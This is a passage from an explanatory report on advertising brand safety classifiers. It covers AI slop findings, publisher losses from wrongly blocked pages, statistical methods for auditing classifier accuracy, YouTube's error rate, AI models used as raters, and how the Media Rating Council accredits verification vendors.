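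The two figures come from different methods applied to the same data. DeepSee, the employer of one of Smith's co-authors, classified whole domains covering $34 million of spending and arrived at 2.4%. Another company, Mobian, evaluated individual pages covering $14.8 million, and people verified the pages it flagged. This gave 1.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56%. The interval covers only sampling error. Verification would catch pages that Mobian wrongly flagged but not slop that it missed, so 1.3% may be too low.

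More than 70% of the slop was graded "premium", a finding that attracted attention. The checks that TAG describes covered invalid traffic (mostly visits by bots), viewability (whether the ad was visible on the screen) and measurability, although the caption on Rijo's explainer attributes the result to brand safety filters. Slop had less invalid traffic than other pages (0.05% against 0.32%) and higher viewability (77.2% against 74.9%). Advertisers also paid about 15% more for it per thousand good-quality impressions. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives a plausible reason: the operators build their pages to load fast and pass verification because their income depends on it.

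TAG's announcement gives no pass rate for brand safety categories. Most of the slop probably passed those filters, since its typical subjects were recipes, hairstyles, travel and parenting, which no safety category is meant to exclude. A classifier that rates an inane but harmless recipe as low risk is correct. If anything failed, it was the advertisers' assumption that a clean report meant the page was worth paying for. IAS made a tool for avoiding such pages generally available only in May 2026, after the study period, and at that point it covered only English text on the open web.

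ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) contains one brand safety measure, the share of placements rated low risk. It was 99.4% for the half of advertisers that got the most from their spending and 97.5% for the other half. The report doesn't indicate how often these ratings were right, and any unsafe page that the classifier missed would count as low risk. A multinational that went to Adalytics had received a similar figure.

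The financial stakes are also uncertain. *AI Slop Is Fooling Advertisers' Verification Tools* (Ostwal, 2026) reports that TAG's chief executive, Mike Zaneis, spoke of possibly "billions of dollars" going to slop but did not explain how TAG reached that figure. The same article cites a forecast of $40.8 billion for automated display advertising in the US in 2026. Applying the study's percentages to that sum gives roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion, so "billions" would require adding other countries or social media, which the percentages do not cover. The sponsors also have a commercial interest here. The study recommends independent certification for publishers and names AAM's programme, and AAM's *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* (2026) recommends it too.

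### What wrongly blocked pages cost publishers

The most widely quoted estimate of publishers' losses is still CHEQ's, which put them at $2.8 billion for 2019, nearly a fifth of what US news sites could otherwise have earned from digital advertising. CHEQ has a commercial interest in the result. The estimate also concerns keyword blocking and predates the widespread use of trained models, so even if it was right at the time, it does not show how much today's classifiers cost publishers.

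Multiplying the number of blocked ads by their price may overstate what publishers lose. When a vendor's tag blocks an ad after the auction, the advertiser has usually already paid for the space. When a platform declines to bid, another advertiser may buy the space for somewhat less. Some of the money that leaves one newspaper also goes to another, which reduces the total loss to publishers.

Classifier errors cause only part of the loss. Suppose a newspaper sells 10 million impressions a month at $5 per thousand, earning $50,000. Vendors flag 44% of the impressions, as in Smith's sample, and the price of those falls by 20% because cautious advertisers stay away. The newspaper loses $4,400 a month, or about 9% of its income. If a quarter of the flags are wrong, errors account for $1,100 of that, and the rest comes from advertisers avoiding subjects they wanted to avoid. The 20% and the quarter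 are invented, and a publisher would need the real figures to estimate its own loss.

A publisher that loads vendors' ratings with its pages could begin to estimate how much a flag lowers ad prices by comparing the prices of ads beside flagged and unflagged articles. It would have to compare articles on similar subjects, because advertisers may pay less to appear beside a report of a murder trial than a restaurant review, whatever the vendor's rating. To estimate how many flags are wrong, someone has to read a sample of the flagged articles and judge each flag.

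## How a classifier's accuracy would be tested

Reading a sample of flagged articles would show how often a classifier flags acceptable content. A full test also needs a sample of the content the classifier passed, because any unsafe content it missed will be there. The statistical methods are well established, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as an error and which content to sample.

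### The steps of a test

To test how well a vendor's tool detects violence on news sites, an auditor would first define violence in enough detail that two people working independently would sort the same pages the same way. The definition would have to specify, for instance, whether a boxing match or a photograph of a covered body counts as violence.

The auditor then draws a random sample of pages, ideally from live advertising traffic. The source of the sample greatly affects the results. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of posts on the social network Bluesky, two of the authors judged the text and images of every post, and a third settled their disagreements. They rated 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky's own moderation had flagged. A classifier that labelled every post unsafe would therefore be 83.7%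 accurate on the flagged posts but only 2.7% accurate on the random ones.

Next, trained raters label each page to produce the reference labels. They should have everything a reader would, including video and sound, but not the vendor's rating, since people tend to defer to an answer they have already seen. Several raters label at least some of the same pages, and the auditor measures how much they agree. If they agree too little, the auditor has to revise the definition or retrain the raters, because otherwise the classifier's score would depend on who labeled the pages.

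The auditor can then compare the classifier's ratings with the labels. Researchers usually report recall, the share of unsafe content that the classifier caught, and precision, the share of flagged content that was unsafe. Publishers will also want to know the share of safe pages that the classifier flagged.

Each rate needs a confidence interval, because a different random sample would have given a slightly different rate. If the auditor repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen items, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. If raters find that 200 of 1,000 flagged pages are safe, the share of wrong flags is 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

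### How much the raters have to agree

Suppose two raters judge 100 pages. Both call 8 pages unsafe, both call 88 safe, and they disagree about the other 4. They agree on 96% of the pages, but Krippendorff's alpha is lower because it corrects for chance agreement.

The raters made 200 judgments, 20 of them "unsafe" and 180 "safe". The chance that two judgments drawn at random would differ is 2 × (20/200) × (180/199), or 18.1%. The raters actually differed on 4% of pages, so alpha is 1 − 4/18.1, or 0.78. This is above the 0.67 minimum but below the 0.8 standard.

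Disputed labels can greatly change a classifier's measured recall, which is the share of unsafe pages it flags. Suppose 8 pages are agreed to be unsafe and 4 others are disputed. A classifier that flags only the 8 has a recall of 100% if the disputed pages are safe and 67% if they are unsafe. An auditor with labels like these should not rank two vendors whose scores are close.

Alpha also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe pages. If the raters had agreed that 48 pages were unsafe and 48 were safe, the same four disagreements would have given an alpha of 0.92. The auditor should therefore report the mix along with the alpha. Agreement between the raters of the Bluesky posts was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, with a sample that included many unsafe posts.

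Raters can also agree and be wrong, for example if none of them watched a page's video. But an agreement check can help explain why vendors disagreed so often in Smith and colleagues' comparison. If trained people reach an agreement score of 0.8 on the same articles, the disagreement probably comes from the classifiers. If people can't agree either, the categories are too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

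### Whose definition counts

A test also has to account for differences in how vendors and advertisers define the same category. Suppose an auditor's common definition of the alcohol category covers only pages that promote heavy drinking, and 40 pages in a sample of 1,000 meet it. One vendor's definition also covers wine reviews and cocktail recipes, so 100 pages meet that one. If the vendor flags exactly those 100 pages, it has a perfect score by its own definition, but 60 of its flags are wrong by the common definition.

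Scoring against the vendor's definition tests whether the vendor delivers what it promised. This is the fairer method for brand suitability, where advertisers can legitimately want different things, but it is easy to exploit. A vendor could define hate speech as any page that contains one of 50 listed slurs, and a keyword list would then get a perfect score while missing most hate speech. Scoring against a common definition prevents this and lets buyers compare vendors, although it penalises a vendor whose classifier is built to a different definition.

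A common definition seems clearly better for the brand safety floor, since the floor is supposed to be the same for every advertiser. For suitability, the auditor could publish two scores, one based on the common definition and one based on the vendor's own. A large gap would show buyers that the vendor's category may not cover what they expect.

Publishing both need not double the work if raters record facts about each page as well as a verdict. They might note whether alcohol appears, whether anyone is drunk and whether the page is a news report, and the auditor could then work out the correct label under each definition. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to classifying videos for Zefr, the verification vendor that employs them, asking AI models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and combining the answers using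 fixed rules. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a moderation system that also separates summarising content from applying the policy. Recording facts works less well for categories that depend on purpose, because raters can agree that a page contains a terrorist group's video and still disagree about whether the page promotes the group.

Some newer classifiers accept a written policy from the customer. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one such model, whose developers tested how well it followed custom policies and how often it flagged benign content. An auditor could test this kind of classifier with a policy the vendor has never seen, which would be close to a new advertiser's experience.

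### YouTube's error rate

YouTube already publishes a measure of this kind, the Advertiser Safety Error Rate, which is the number of ad impressions on unsafe content divided by total ad impressions. "Unsafe" covers everything on GARM's brand safety floor. Google draws 1,000 impressions at random each day, five days a week, and trained raters judge the video behind each one. The published figure averages 60 days of samples, or 60,000 impressions, which take twelve weeks to collect. Google puts the rate at under 1%, with a 95% margin of error of 5% to 10% of the measured value.

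By June 2026, Google was taking a separate 1,000 samples a day from Shorts, YouTube's short-video format, according to PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts gets its first MRC brand safety accreditation* (2026). The measure leaves out one part of the floor, the promotion of illegal arms sales, because YouTube bans such videos altogether. This is a weak reason, since an error rate is meant to count what got past the rules.

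The stated margin is roughly right. With 60,000 impressions and a rate of 1%, the formula above gives a margin of plus or minus 0.08 percentage points, or 8% of the rate. At a rate of 0.5%, the margin is 0.056 points, or about 11% of the rate. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin is below 10% of the rate only if the rate is above about 0.64%. So if Google's range is accurate and its sampling is as simple as it sounds, the rate is probably closer to 1% than to zero. But the range may be loose, since a 5% margin would require a rate of about 2.5%.

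Daily figures are much less reliable. At a rate of 0.5%, a day's 1,000 impressions would include five unsafe ones on average, but could easily include two or nine.

The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling. It doesn't account for raters' mistakes or for videos that Google can't review because their owners have deleted them or made them private. Google considers the effect of these missing videos insignificant, but an auditor should check, because owners may be quicker to remove videos that break the rules.

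In 2021 Google commissioned Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review a related measure, the share of YouTube views that go to videos that break the site's rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, found the sampling method sound and thought rater errors were unlikely to be common, given the raters' training and support. But he did not evaluate the quality of their reviews and had no access to the underlying data. He also gave the rate as 0.18% in a table but as about 0.01% in his conclusion, apparently mistaking the margin of error for the estimate.

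### Why blocked content needs its own sample

A low error rate among the pages that keep their ads is good for advertisers, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from it about how many acceptable pages or videos lost theirs. Suppose that 0.5% of 1,000,000 pages are unsafe, and a tool catches 90% of the unsafe pages and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Only 500 of the 945,750 pages it approves, about 0.05%, are unsafe, but it wrongly flags 49,750 safe pages.

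| | Unsafe pages | Safe pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 500 | 945,250 | 945,750 |
| Blocked | 4,500 | 49,750 | 54,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 0.05% of the pages the tool passed are unsafe, but 49,750 of the 54,250 pages it blocked, or 92%, are safe. Without the tool, 99.5% of the pages carrying ads would have been safe.

Google's *Connect with audiences on safe, relevant content* claims that YouTube advertising "meets 99% effectiveness for brand safety". This figure describes what is left after filtering, so to work out how effective the filter was, a buyer would also need to know how much unsafe content there was before it.

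The measure also gives vendors little reason to avoid flagging safe pages. If the vendor in the example improved its tool so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of safe pages, it would block 9,950 of them instead of 49,750. That would help publishers, but the share of unsafe pages among those passed would fall only from 0.053% to 0.051%. A vendor judged on that figure alone would do better to catch a few more unsafe pages, even if it wrongly flagged thousands more safe ones.

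YouTube's method can't detect wrongly blocked videos, because Google samples ad impressions and a video that gets no ads has none. An auditor therefore has to sample blocked content separately. This part of the test takes relatively little work. In the example, raters who read 1,000 blocked pages could estimate the safe share to within 1.7 percentage points.

Rocky Moss, the chief executive of DeepSee, argued in Digiday's *AI Briefing* in 2024 that vendors should release more detailed data on the accuracy of their page ratings and explain how they avoid false positives. He accepted that any classifier will produce some false positives and false negatives, but said it was dishonest to sell one without disclosing this.

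### Finding rare mistakes

Measuring missed unsafe content requires raters to read many more pages. A random sample of 60,000 passed pages from the example would include about 32 unsafe ones, which would give a margin of error of about 35% of the estimated rate of unsafe pages. Raters would have to read about 726,000 pages to reduce that margin to 10%.

Stratified sampling lets an auditor reach the same precision with fewer reviews. The auditor sorts content into groups by estimated risk, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and weights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. Barnett gives an illustration based on YouTube's method, in which 0.2% of views break the rules and raters review 4,000 views a day. About half the sample comes from the lowest-risk group, which has 80% of the views, and 6% comes from the highest-risk group, which has 1% of the views.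 The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would have to be about 70% larger to match that precision.

Pinterest uses a more flexible version to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues explain that an item's chance of selection rises with both its number of views and its risk score from Pinterest's own models. The calculation then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that oversampling risky items does not inflate the estimate. Pinterest also adds a small constant to every risk score so that even items with very low scores can be selected.

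An auditor who used the vendor's own scores in this way would depend heavily on that constant, because a sample that concentrated on high scores would include few of the unsafe pages that the vendor's classifier had rated acceptable. Scores from a competitor's classifier would probably be more useful for finding those pages.

### Pages, views and averages

The same mistakes can produce very different error rates depending on whether the auditor counts pages or views. Suppose a news site has 1,000 acceptable articles. Ten popular ones get 50,000 views each, and the other 990 get 500 each. If a classifier wrongly blocks two of the popular articles and ten of the others, it has blocked 1.2% of the articles but 10.6% of the views.

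Weighting by impressions makes sense for advertisers, because an unsafe page matters to them only if their ads appear on it. Views are also a reasonable guide to the income a publisher loses when its pages are blocked. Blocked pages have no ad impressions, so the auditor would have to count their page views or bid requests instead. But a view-weighted rate mostly reflects a small number of popular pages and could hide poor performance on small sites, so the auditor should also report a rate that counts every page equally.

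Averages can also hide failures in particular languages. The models that Levi and colleagues tested performed worse on videos not in English. For example, all of them classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content. In January, the Media Rating Council (2026) accredited Zefr's ratings of YouTube videos only for content in English. But the error rate it accredits for YouTube is a single figure for the whole platform, according to a letter from the council's chief executive, Ivie (2026).

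A general sample can be broken down by group afterwards, but it often contains too few items from small groups to give a precise error rate. Dobi and colleagues designed their daily sample so that Pinterest can calculate separate rates by country or by the age of the content. A language with 5% of YouTube's ad impressions, however, would supply only about 3,000 of the 60,000 samples. At an error rate of 0.5%, only 15 of those would be unsafe, and the margin of error would be about half the rate. An auditor who wants a usable figure for Portuguese has to draw extra Portuguese samples.

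An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one type of publisher. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of safe pages overall could be wrongly flagging 40% of those on news sites for gay readers, if those sites make up 1% of the sample. Keyword lists have marked down LGBTQ creators before, so an auditor should sample such sites separately. The auditor should do the same for general news, which vendors flag much more often than specialist news.

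### AI models as raters

Paying people to label all these extra samples would be expensive. Large multimodal models, which can process text, images and sometimes video, are much cheaper. Levi and colleagues compared six of them with Zefr's professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Each of three categories had 500 videos: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers have to avoid by law. The reviewers and the models considered at most the first 60 seconds of each video. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

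| Rater | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

The models made some of the same mistakes as the old keyword lists. Two of them classified a video about a lawn care company as drug content because its title was "grass dealer", and the Gemini models labeled a video about sex toys as children's content. Pictures and sound helped most with death, injury and military conflict, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.79 from the text alone and 0.91 with the video.

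The human score of 0.98 is probably too high. The reviewers produced the labels themselves and a senior colleague checked a sample of their work, so the score measures how rarely the colleague overruled them. In one case, a reviewer passed a video about a fictional serial killer that every model had flagged, and the senior colleague sided with the models. An independent panel might have sided with the models more often. The models in the study are also several generations old, so the gap between them and the reviewers may well have closed.

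The scores would not carry over to live traffic, because 55% of the videos in the sample were risky. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 154 of the 677 safe videos, or 23%. If it wrongly flagged the same share of safe videos on a platform where 1% of videos were risky, about 96% of its flags would be wrong. The safe videos in Zefr's sample were presumably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the share of wrong flags should be lower in practice, but it could still be much higher than an F1 score of 0.91 suggests.

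Pinterest routinely uses a multimodal model to label content for its daily estimates of policy violations. Dobi and colleagues report that the model is about 15 times faster than human review, at less than a tenth of the cost, and that its decisions are of comparable quality. Before Pinterest uses a model to measure violations of a given policy, it compares the model's labels with those of experts and with the majority vote of three human raters. It then continues to check the model's labels against human labels on random subsamples.

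These checks are necessary because a rater's false positives can greatly inflate the measured rate when unsafe content is rare. If a rater catches a share *r* of unsafe items and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, and the true unsafe rate is *θ*, the measured rate will be *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and the rater catches 90% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 0.2% of safe ones. The measured rate is then 0.65%, which is 30% too high and well outside the margin of error that Google states for YouTube. An auditor can use *r* and *f* to calculate the true rate from the measured one, but has to estimate *r* and *f* from human labels.

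This applies to human raters as much as to models. But an auditor who uses a model as a rater may choose the same underlying model as the vendor's classifier. The two are then likely to misread the same pages, and the test will count those mistakes as correct answers. It would be sensible for a model from a different developer to label most of the sample, and for people to label a random part of it and every page on which the model and the classifier disagree.

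### Retesting after updates

Test results soon go out of date when a classifier is updated often. Google retrains YouTube's brand safety models daily on newly reviewed videos, more often than any auditor could run a full test. Every few months it also introduces new model designs and reclassifies all the videos on the site.

Continuous measurement helps, but averaging over a long period can hide a bad update. Suppose YouTube's error rate is 0.5% and a faulty update triples it overnight to 1.5%. Because the published figure averages 60 days of samples, it would take six weeks of sampling to reach 1%, the level above which Google promises to notify advertisers. For the related measure he reviewed, Barnett suggested averaging over several periods of different lengths, which would reveal such a jump sooner.

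According to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026), the council's existing standards require services to test new AI models before deployment and to disclose and quantify the effects of material changes in method. The guidance also suggests that buyers ask vendors how often they retrain their models and what notice they give. If a model is retrained daily, it is unclear which changes are material, because each day's change may be trivial but the model could be quite different after a year.

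The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers keep retraining. Under a law passed in 2022, it can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the product. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests that each change must pass, and the risks involved. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

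A plan for a content classifier might allow daily retraining as long as the rates of missed unsafe content and wrongly blocked content stay below agreed limits. The rates would also have to stay below those limits in each major language and on general news sites. A new model design or a new language would require a full test. Unlike the FDA, which can keep a product off the market, an auditor in advertising could only withdraw its approval.

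Comparing two versions of a classifier requires much less human review than testing one from scratch. Suppose an auditor runs the old and new versions on the same 100,000 pages, and they classify 300 of them differently. Raters need to review only those 300, because on every other page the two versions are either both right or both wrong. If the new version is right on 180 and the old one on 120, the new version classifies 60 more pages correctly overall. The auditor should also check which pages changed, since an update could catch more violent videos while wrongly blocking more war reporting.

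If the vendor has access to the test pages, it can tune its model to them and improve its score without improving the product. Testers in some other fields keep their samples hidden for this reason. An auditor would also need to add new pages regularly, because a new war or epidemic can make a classifier less accurate even if the vendor has changed nothing.

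## How the Media Rating Council accredits classifiers

The MRC already requires vendors to do some of this testing, and accounting firms check the vendors' work. The MRC is a non-profit body in New York whose members include media companies, advertisers, agencies and trade associations. It writes standards, oversees audits against them and decides which services to accredit, but does no measurement itself.

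The Media Rating Council originated in a congressional investigation into the accuracy of broadcast ratings. Oren Harris, an Arkansas congressman who chaired the House commerce committee, opened the investigation in 1960, and public hearings followed in 1963 and 1964. According to PPC Land's *Explaining Media Rating Council* (2026), the committee preferred self-regulation with independent audits to government oversight. The industry set up the Broadcast Rating Council, later renamed the Media Rating Council, and the Justice Department found no antitrust violation when it reviewed the arrangement in July 1964.

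The council's Minimum Standards for Media Rating Research also date from 1964 and, with revisions, still apply to everything it accredits. They were written with audience surveys in mind. The council's *Audit and Accreditation Process* still lists respondent recruitment among the things auditors examine and response rates among the things services must disclose. A content classifier has no respondents, so the requirements that matter most for it are in the 2012 guideline for property-level services and the 2018 supplement for content-level ones.

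### From application to vote

Accreditation is voluntary, and a vendor chooses which products to submit and under which of the two documents. A vendor that applies must give the MRC complete information, comply with the minimum standards, and accept and pay for an annual audit.

The process starts with a pre-audit, or gap analysis, which MediaPost's *Measurement Quality Through Accreditation* describes as collaborative. The vendor learns where its product falls short of the standards and can fix the problems before the full audit. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Pre-Audit Policy* (2023) allows MRC staff, in some circumstances, to show the pre-audit report to a committee of members who have signed confidentiality agreements.

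Until the final vote, the Media Rating Council (MRC) describes an unaccredited product as "under review". The MRC's *Services Under Review* shows that this label can cover both a vendor that has just begun its pre-audit and one that has been through several audits and is still working on the findings, so a buyer can learn very little from it about a vendor's progress. Cuende, which measures audiences for outdoor advertising, finished its pre-audit in August 2021. Members reviewed its first full audit in March 2024, and the company withdrew in June 2026 without having won accreditation.

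A specialised team of accountants carries out the full audit, which can take thousands of hours, as AdExchanger's *An Update on Nielsen's Re-accreditation Journey* reports. The auditors examine how the service collects and processes data, how it controls its computer systems, and whether its public descriptions of its methods are accurate. For YouTube's first brand safety accreditation, they reviewed the rules on which videos may carry ads, the technology that analyses uploads, and the human raters who supplement it, according to Google's *YouTube achieves MRC brand safety milestone*. Their report describes the service's main strengths and weaknesses, and only the MRC's members, the accounting firm and the service may read it.

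The Media Rating Council's *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008) gives the final decision on accreditation to the board, not the accountants. The board relies on the judgment of an audit committee and an operating committee, which for classifiers is the digital committee. Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?* puts the board at about 170, because every member has a seat. Each membership carries one vote, and a company can hold more than one membership. Companies that only supply measurement, such as Nielsen, cannot join. That rule would exclude a company that only does verification, but presumably not a platform that sells advertising and also rates its own content.

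If the vote is favourable, the MRC's chief executive, George Ivie, writes the company a letter stating what the accreditation covers. The company may then put the MRC's logo on the audited product. The MRC also reviews companies' announcements. Under its *Accreditation Representation Policy* (2024), an announcement should not name the accounting firm, and the MRC will not approve one that mentions competitors.

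### Renewal, suspension and withdrawal

A service has to pass an audit every year to stay accredited, and a material change in its method triggers a new review. The MRC can also suspend or remove accreditation. Its best-known suspension was of Nielsen. In May 2021, the MRC found that Nielsen's television ratings had undercounted viewing among adults aged 18 to 49 by 2% to 6%. The Video Advertising Bureau, a trade body, calculated that each ratings point of undercounting was worth about $39 million in revenue. The MRC suspended accreditation of Nielsen's national and local television services that September.

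The suspension had no legal force, but it weakened a standard that buyers and sellers had relied on in their contracts, and it gave Nielsen's rival Comscore an opportunity. In 2004, by contrast, Nielsen introduced its new local audience meters in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago even though the MRC had refused to accredit them. Withholding accreditation therefore works as a sanction only to the extent that customers care about it.

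The MRC is reluctant to remove accreditation. Ivie told an online seminar that doing so is "very, very hard" because it creates tension and can destabilise trading, AdExchanger reported. The MRC does not always explain its decisions to remove accreditation. In 2025 it revoked accreditation for Nielsen's radio ratings in seven markets without giving a reason, according to Radio Ink's *MRC Revokes Nielsen Audio Accreditation in Seven Markets*. The reason would matter to advertisers because a vendor could lose accreditation over a late document or a classifier that has stopped working, and only the failed classifier would call for changing vendors.

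### How narrow a scope can be

The MRC's accreditation of Zefr, for example, covers content-level labelling and reporting of brand safety and suitability on YouTube, according to the letter that Ivie (2026) sent to Zefr on 20 January. It applies to English-language videos and music videos with in-stream ads, which play before, during or after a video. It covers viewing on desktop computers, mobile browsers, mobile apps and connected televisions.

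The letter excludes Shorts, YouTube TV, Google TV, the masthead (the large ad at the top of YouTube's home page), videos on the outside sites and apps that Google calls Video Partners, and "volumetric data". It does not define the last term, which presumably means totals, such as how much content Zefr placed in each category.

Suppose an advertiser spends $100,000 a month on video ads and has Zefr rate all the content. It spends $40,000 on English-language in-stream ads on YouTube, $25,000 on Shorts, $20,000 on Spanish-language videos on YouTube and $15,000 on TikTok. The accreditation covers only the ratings for the first $40,000 of spending. The ratings for the other $60,000 may be just as good, but the accreditation gives the advertiser no assurance about them.

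According to the letter, accreditation also indicates that Zefr's reported statistics comply with the MRC's and the IAB's standards, with the procedures Zefr described in its answers to an MRC questionnaire, and with the procedures in its own manuals and reports. The last two conditions concern whether Zefr does what it has told the MRC or its customers it does. In the terms used earlier, this is largely a process audit combined with a claim audit, and the letter contains no error rate.

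### What the 2018 supplement requires

The standards determine how demanding the first condition is. The supplement, whose full title is *Enhanced Content Level Context and Brand Safety*, requires a vendor to analyse the text, images, video and audio of each individual page or item. The vendor in the earlier example, whose reviewers signed every form on time but never opened a video, would fail on this requirement alone, but a vendor that analysed every video and often misjudged them could still meet it.

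The Media Rating Council requires a vendor to keep the data it uses to train a model separate from the data it uses to evaluate it. A model might score 99% on pages it was trained on and 85% on new ones, and only the lower figure is useful to a buyer. People must also review the model's output, and the vendor must use their findings to update the model several times a year.

The supplement also has rules on refreshing ratings. A newspaper may publish three paragraphs on the station bombing and add footage of the explosion an hour later, so a rating of the first version would be out of date before most people had read the article.

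Vendors need an "unknown" class for content they could not classify. Suppose a vendor tries to rate 1,000 pages, finds 9 unsafe and cannot load 100. If it counts those 100 as safe, it will report that 0.9% of pages were unsafe. If it reports them as unknown, the advertiser can work out that the true share is between 0.9% and 10.9%, assuming the other ratings are right. A separate class would also clarify whether ratings like IAS's lowest risk level, which is also its default, reflect an actual assessment.

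Adjacency rules determine which content counts as next to an ad. This is fairly obvious on a page with one article. In a social media feed, an ad might have a recipe above it, a holiday photograph below it and a street fight one post further down. A vendor that checks only the nearest posts would pass the placement, while one that checks further would flag it. The two vendors would report different rates of unsafe placements even if their classifiers agreed about every post.

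The supplement also has rules for sampling, which apply when a vendor examines only part of the content, and it requires vendors to disclose their errors and limitations. According to the Media Rating Council, services must make the required disclosures available to all their customers. If a vendor rates a publisher's articles without a contract, the publisher is not a customer and has no right to these disclosures, but it could join the MRC and read the audit report under a confidentiality agreement.

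### What it leaves to the vendor

The supplement adopts the industry's brand safety floor by reference but leaves other categories open, to allow for buyers who want to avoid different things and tolerate different levels of risk. A passage quoted by Ivie and colleagues requires vendors to give "consistent and discrete reporting" so that each customer can choose. Two accredited vendors could therefore define alcohol or political content quite differently and disagree about the same page without either breaching the standard. This is sensible for suitability, where advertisers differ, but it means a buyer can't treat accredited ratings as interchangeable. The low agreement that Smith and colleagues found between vendors would not, by itself, be grounds for refusing any of them accreditation.

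The supplement also does not appear to set a minimum accuracy. The Media Rating Council defines reliability as a model's ability to produce valid and accurate outputs "based on stated expectations for the model", so the model is judged against the vendor's own expectations. A vendor meets this definition if it discloses the share of unsafe videos it expects to miss and then misses that share, whether it is 5% or 30%.

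In practice there may be an unwritten minimum for how well a classifier must perform. The members who vote include advertisers, who seem unlikely to accredit a service whose audit showed that it missed most of the unsafe content it examined. But nobody outside the MRC knows what that minimum is, or whether the members applied the same one to Google and Zefr, so a vendor can't find out before applying how good its classifier has to be.

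The problems with publishing a threshold don't seem to justify having none, but they are reasons to set thresholds carefully, and perhaps only for the floor, where definitions are already shared. A single threshold would make little sense across categories, since missing 5% of terrorist propaganda is much worse than missing 5% of cocktail recipes. Publishing one could also encourage vendors to define their categories so that they were easy to classify.

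### Who may say "brand safety"

The MRC published the stricter standard in its 2018 supplement. Seven years later, Ivie and colleagues wrote that few organisations had developed content-level capabilities and submitted them for audit, and that even fewer had achieved accreditation. Vendors had little reason to seek content-level accreditation, because they could call a product "brand safety" with only property-level accreditation.

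The October 2025 policy was meant to remove that option. A vendor with only property-level accreditation may not use the term in the names of its services and metrics, its marketing, its press releases or its descriptions of its methods. A vendor with content-level accreditation may use the term only for environments where it has the capability, so one that can analyse YouTube videos may not use it for web pages it rates by their text. A vendor that breaks the rule must change the wording before the MRC will continue its accreditation.

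Property-level vendors also have to tell customers more. They must state that they ignore images, video and audio and that their ratings give no assurance of brand safety. They must disclose how often they crawl pages, how long they keep a rating before checking it again, and whether they relied on an app store's description to rate an app. They must also disclose the error in their classifications, from sampling and other causes. The error disclosure should help buyers most, because vendors rarely publish error rates.

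The MRC will no longer consider a new property-level service unless the vendor firmly commits to developing content-level capabilities and submitting them to audit where possible. It has also promised to discuss with its board whether to require content-level analysis for all ad verification, but gave no timetable.

However, the policy allows property-level vendors to use the word "suitability", with the right disclaimers. This is slightly odd, because suitability often involves finer judgments than safety, such as whether a video of a battle is news or entertainment, and a tool that reads only text is poorly equipped to make them. The MRC has in effect reserved "safety" for a method of analysis, while advertisers and platforms use "safety" and "suitability" to distinguish kinds of content, so a buyer who has learned the usual meaning could easily misread the label.

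The policy also applies only to companies that seek MRC accreditation. The MRC cannot stop a vendor that has never applied from selling a keyword list as "brand safety".

The grace period ended on 18 April 2026, and there is little public evidence of how vendors responded. The MRC's list of decisions for April to June includes no vendor that lost accreditation for misusing the term. Some vendors used the new definition in their marketing. Peer39, which sells page-level classification, told buyers that what they had considered safe might no longer meet the MRC's standards. It said the definition required analysis of a page's text and structure and, "where possible", visual and audio cues. This is looser than the MRC's wording, which requires analysis of images, video and audio as well as text. Peer39's accreditation, which the MRC continued in June, covers impressions, viewability and the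 filtering of invalid traffic, but not brand safety.

### Who is accredited, and for what

The MRC publishes a list of its decisions every quarter. The table combines the lists for October 2025 to June 2026 with a chart of large platforms that the MRC updated on 9 July 2026.

| Company | Status for rating content |
|---|---|
| Google | Content-level accreditation for YouTube in-stream ads and Shorts |
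| Zefr | Content-level accreditation for English-language in-stream video on YouTube |
| DoubleVerify | Property-level accreditation only |
| IAS | Ad verification excluded from its main accreditation; YouTube classification probably still under review |
| Meta | No decision in these lists |
| TikTok | Withdrew from the process in December 2025 |

Google has the broadest content-level accreditation. The Ivie letter of May 2026 continued it for in-stream ads sold through Google Ads and Display & Video 360, and for YouTube's published error rate. According to the Media Rating Council's second-quarter list (2026), members also voted in April to add Google's "processes and controls" for Shorts. The list mentions the error rate only under in-stream ads.

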